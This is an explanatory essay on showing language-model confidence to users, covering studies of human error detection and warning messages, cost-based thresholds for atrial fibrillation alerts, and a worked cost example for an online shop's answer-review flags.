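*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people could tell whether answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 75% to 78%. People who read the models' normal explanations scored 59% to 60%, only a little better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

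That gap would be expensive for the online shop. Under the normal-distribution assumption used earlier for repeated sampling, flags with an AUROC of 75% save the shop about 14 cents a query. If staff instead picked out the doubtful answers by reading them, with an AUROC of 59%, the shop would save about a tenth of a cent. The models are old, and the shop's staff would know more about its products than these participants knew about physics or law, but a confidence score can lose its value if the reader never sees it.

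Steyvers and colleagues then examined the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, so that doubtful answers begin with "I am not sure". They selected matching responses from an experiment that had varied the wording independently of confidence. People's judgements of the model's answers improved, but their final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Across all those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

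People who doubted an answer in this experiment could rely only on their own knowledge, whereas worried players in the salting game could salt the road, which always worked. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier trial by Zhang and others. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. A confidence score is more useful to someone who can consult a document or a specialist.

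Showing people uncertainty can discourage them from checking an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which participants could click links and search the web. Showing uncertainty for individual tokens made them agree with the AI more often without improving their ability to find errors. Showing it for relations within the answer made them check outside sources less, apparently because they relied on the display instead. If people catch errors by checking, such a display could be worse than none.

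A general warning applies equally to every answer, so, like a forecast of the base rate, it gives people no reason to check one answer rather than another. In a 500-person study, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health information. The messages reduced trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, but they did not gain that confidence either.

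### Consequences instead of confidence

Another approach is to translate the probability into what is likely to happen if the user acts on it. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) does this for a model that uses wearable sensors to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. A false alarm costs $690 for a further test and a doctor's review. The cost of a missed case is the patient's yearly risk of stroke multiplied by $44,929, the cost of treating a stroke.

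Suppose the model gives a patient a 30% chance of having atrial fibrillation. If the patient's stroke risk with the condition is 5.5% a year, doing nothing has an expected cost of $741, compared with $483 for a follow-up. If the stroke risk is 2.5%, the expected cost of doing nothing falls to $337, and a follow-up isn't worthwhile. A follow-up becomes worthwhile when the chance of atrial fibrillation exceeds 22% for the first patient and 38% for the second. A doctor who saw only the 30% figure would have to work this out alone.

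Bench also used the expected costs to decide which predictions to set aside. On the original data, this lowered the average cost of the remaining predictions by 3.5% to 13.2% compared with setting aside the predictions with the lowest confidence. The gain was largest when a missed case had the highest cost. With moderate noise added to the sensor data, the results ranged from 0.5% worse to 12.9% better. The gain was smaller when both methods used a 50% threshold for a follow-up, so part of it came from using the right threshold.

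These savings leave out the predictions that were set aside. Bench assumes patients can replace them with a new measurement at almost no cost. At the highest stroke risk, setting aside half of the 15,377 predictions removed 4,919 false alarms but also 1,941 correct detections. Any delay or expense for those patients would reduce the benefit. Bench calls the cost model a toy and does not test whether clinicians understand expected costs better or make better decisions with them.

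### Letting software apply the threshold

If people use probabilities poorly, software could apply the threshold for them. The shop can send every answer with more than a 10% chance of error to a reviewer and release the rest, without having to show customers a confidence score. This avoids the problem LeClerc found with advice, because nobody has to choose whether to follow it, although the reviewers still have to do their work.

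The software needs a calibrated probability, the cost of acting and the loss that acting would prevent, though approximate values may be enough. The shop's flags lead to the same actions at any error cost between $7.43 and $116, so the software would still make the right decisions with only a rough estimate of the true $20 cost.

A single threshold fails when one system serves users with very different stakes, and the deployer rarely knows those stakes. Bench's software would need each patient's stroke risk, which the sensor can't measure. Bench also warns that showing an expected cost without the assumptions behind it could give a false impression of objectivity.

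Automatic rules also need monitoring. When Bench added noise to the sensor data, false alarms at a 50% threshold rose from 409 to 3,746, while missed cases fell from 3,464 to 2,867. At $690 each, the additional false alarms would cost $2.3 million. A nurse might notice that too many patients were suddenly coming in for follow-ups, but software would keep referring them unless someone had programmed it to detect the increase.

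Deployers can let people override the software, but they should record whether the overrides help. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who overrode the model's answer did slightly worse on average than if they had kept it. An experienced customs officer who knows the goods might still improve on the software's decisions.

The shop can measure how much the flags actually save by hiding them on a random half of its answers and comparing the total cost of each half, including reviews and uncorrected errors. If reviewers check only half of the flagged answers, the flags save 22 cents per answer. Detecting that saving reliably would take at least 2,600 answers in each half, because a few $20 errors account for most of the cost. Someone would also have to check all 5,200 answers, at $2 each, to find out which were wrong.
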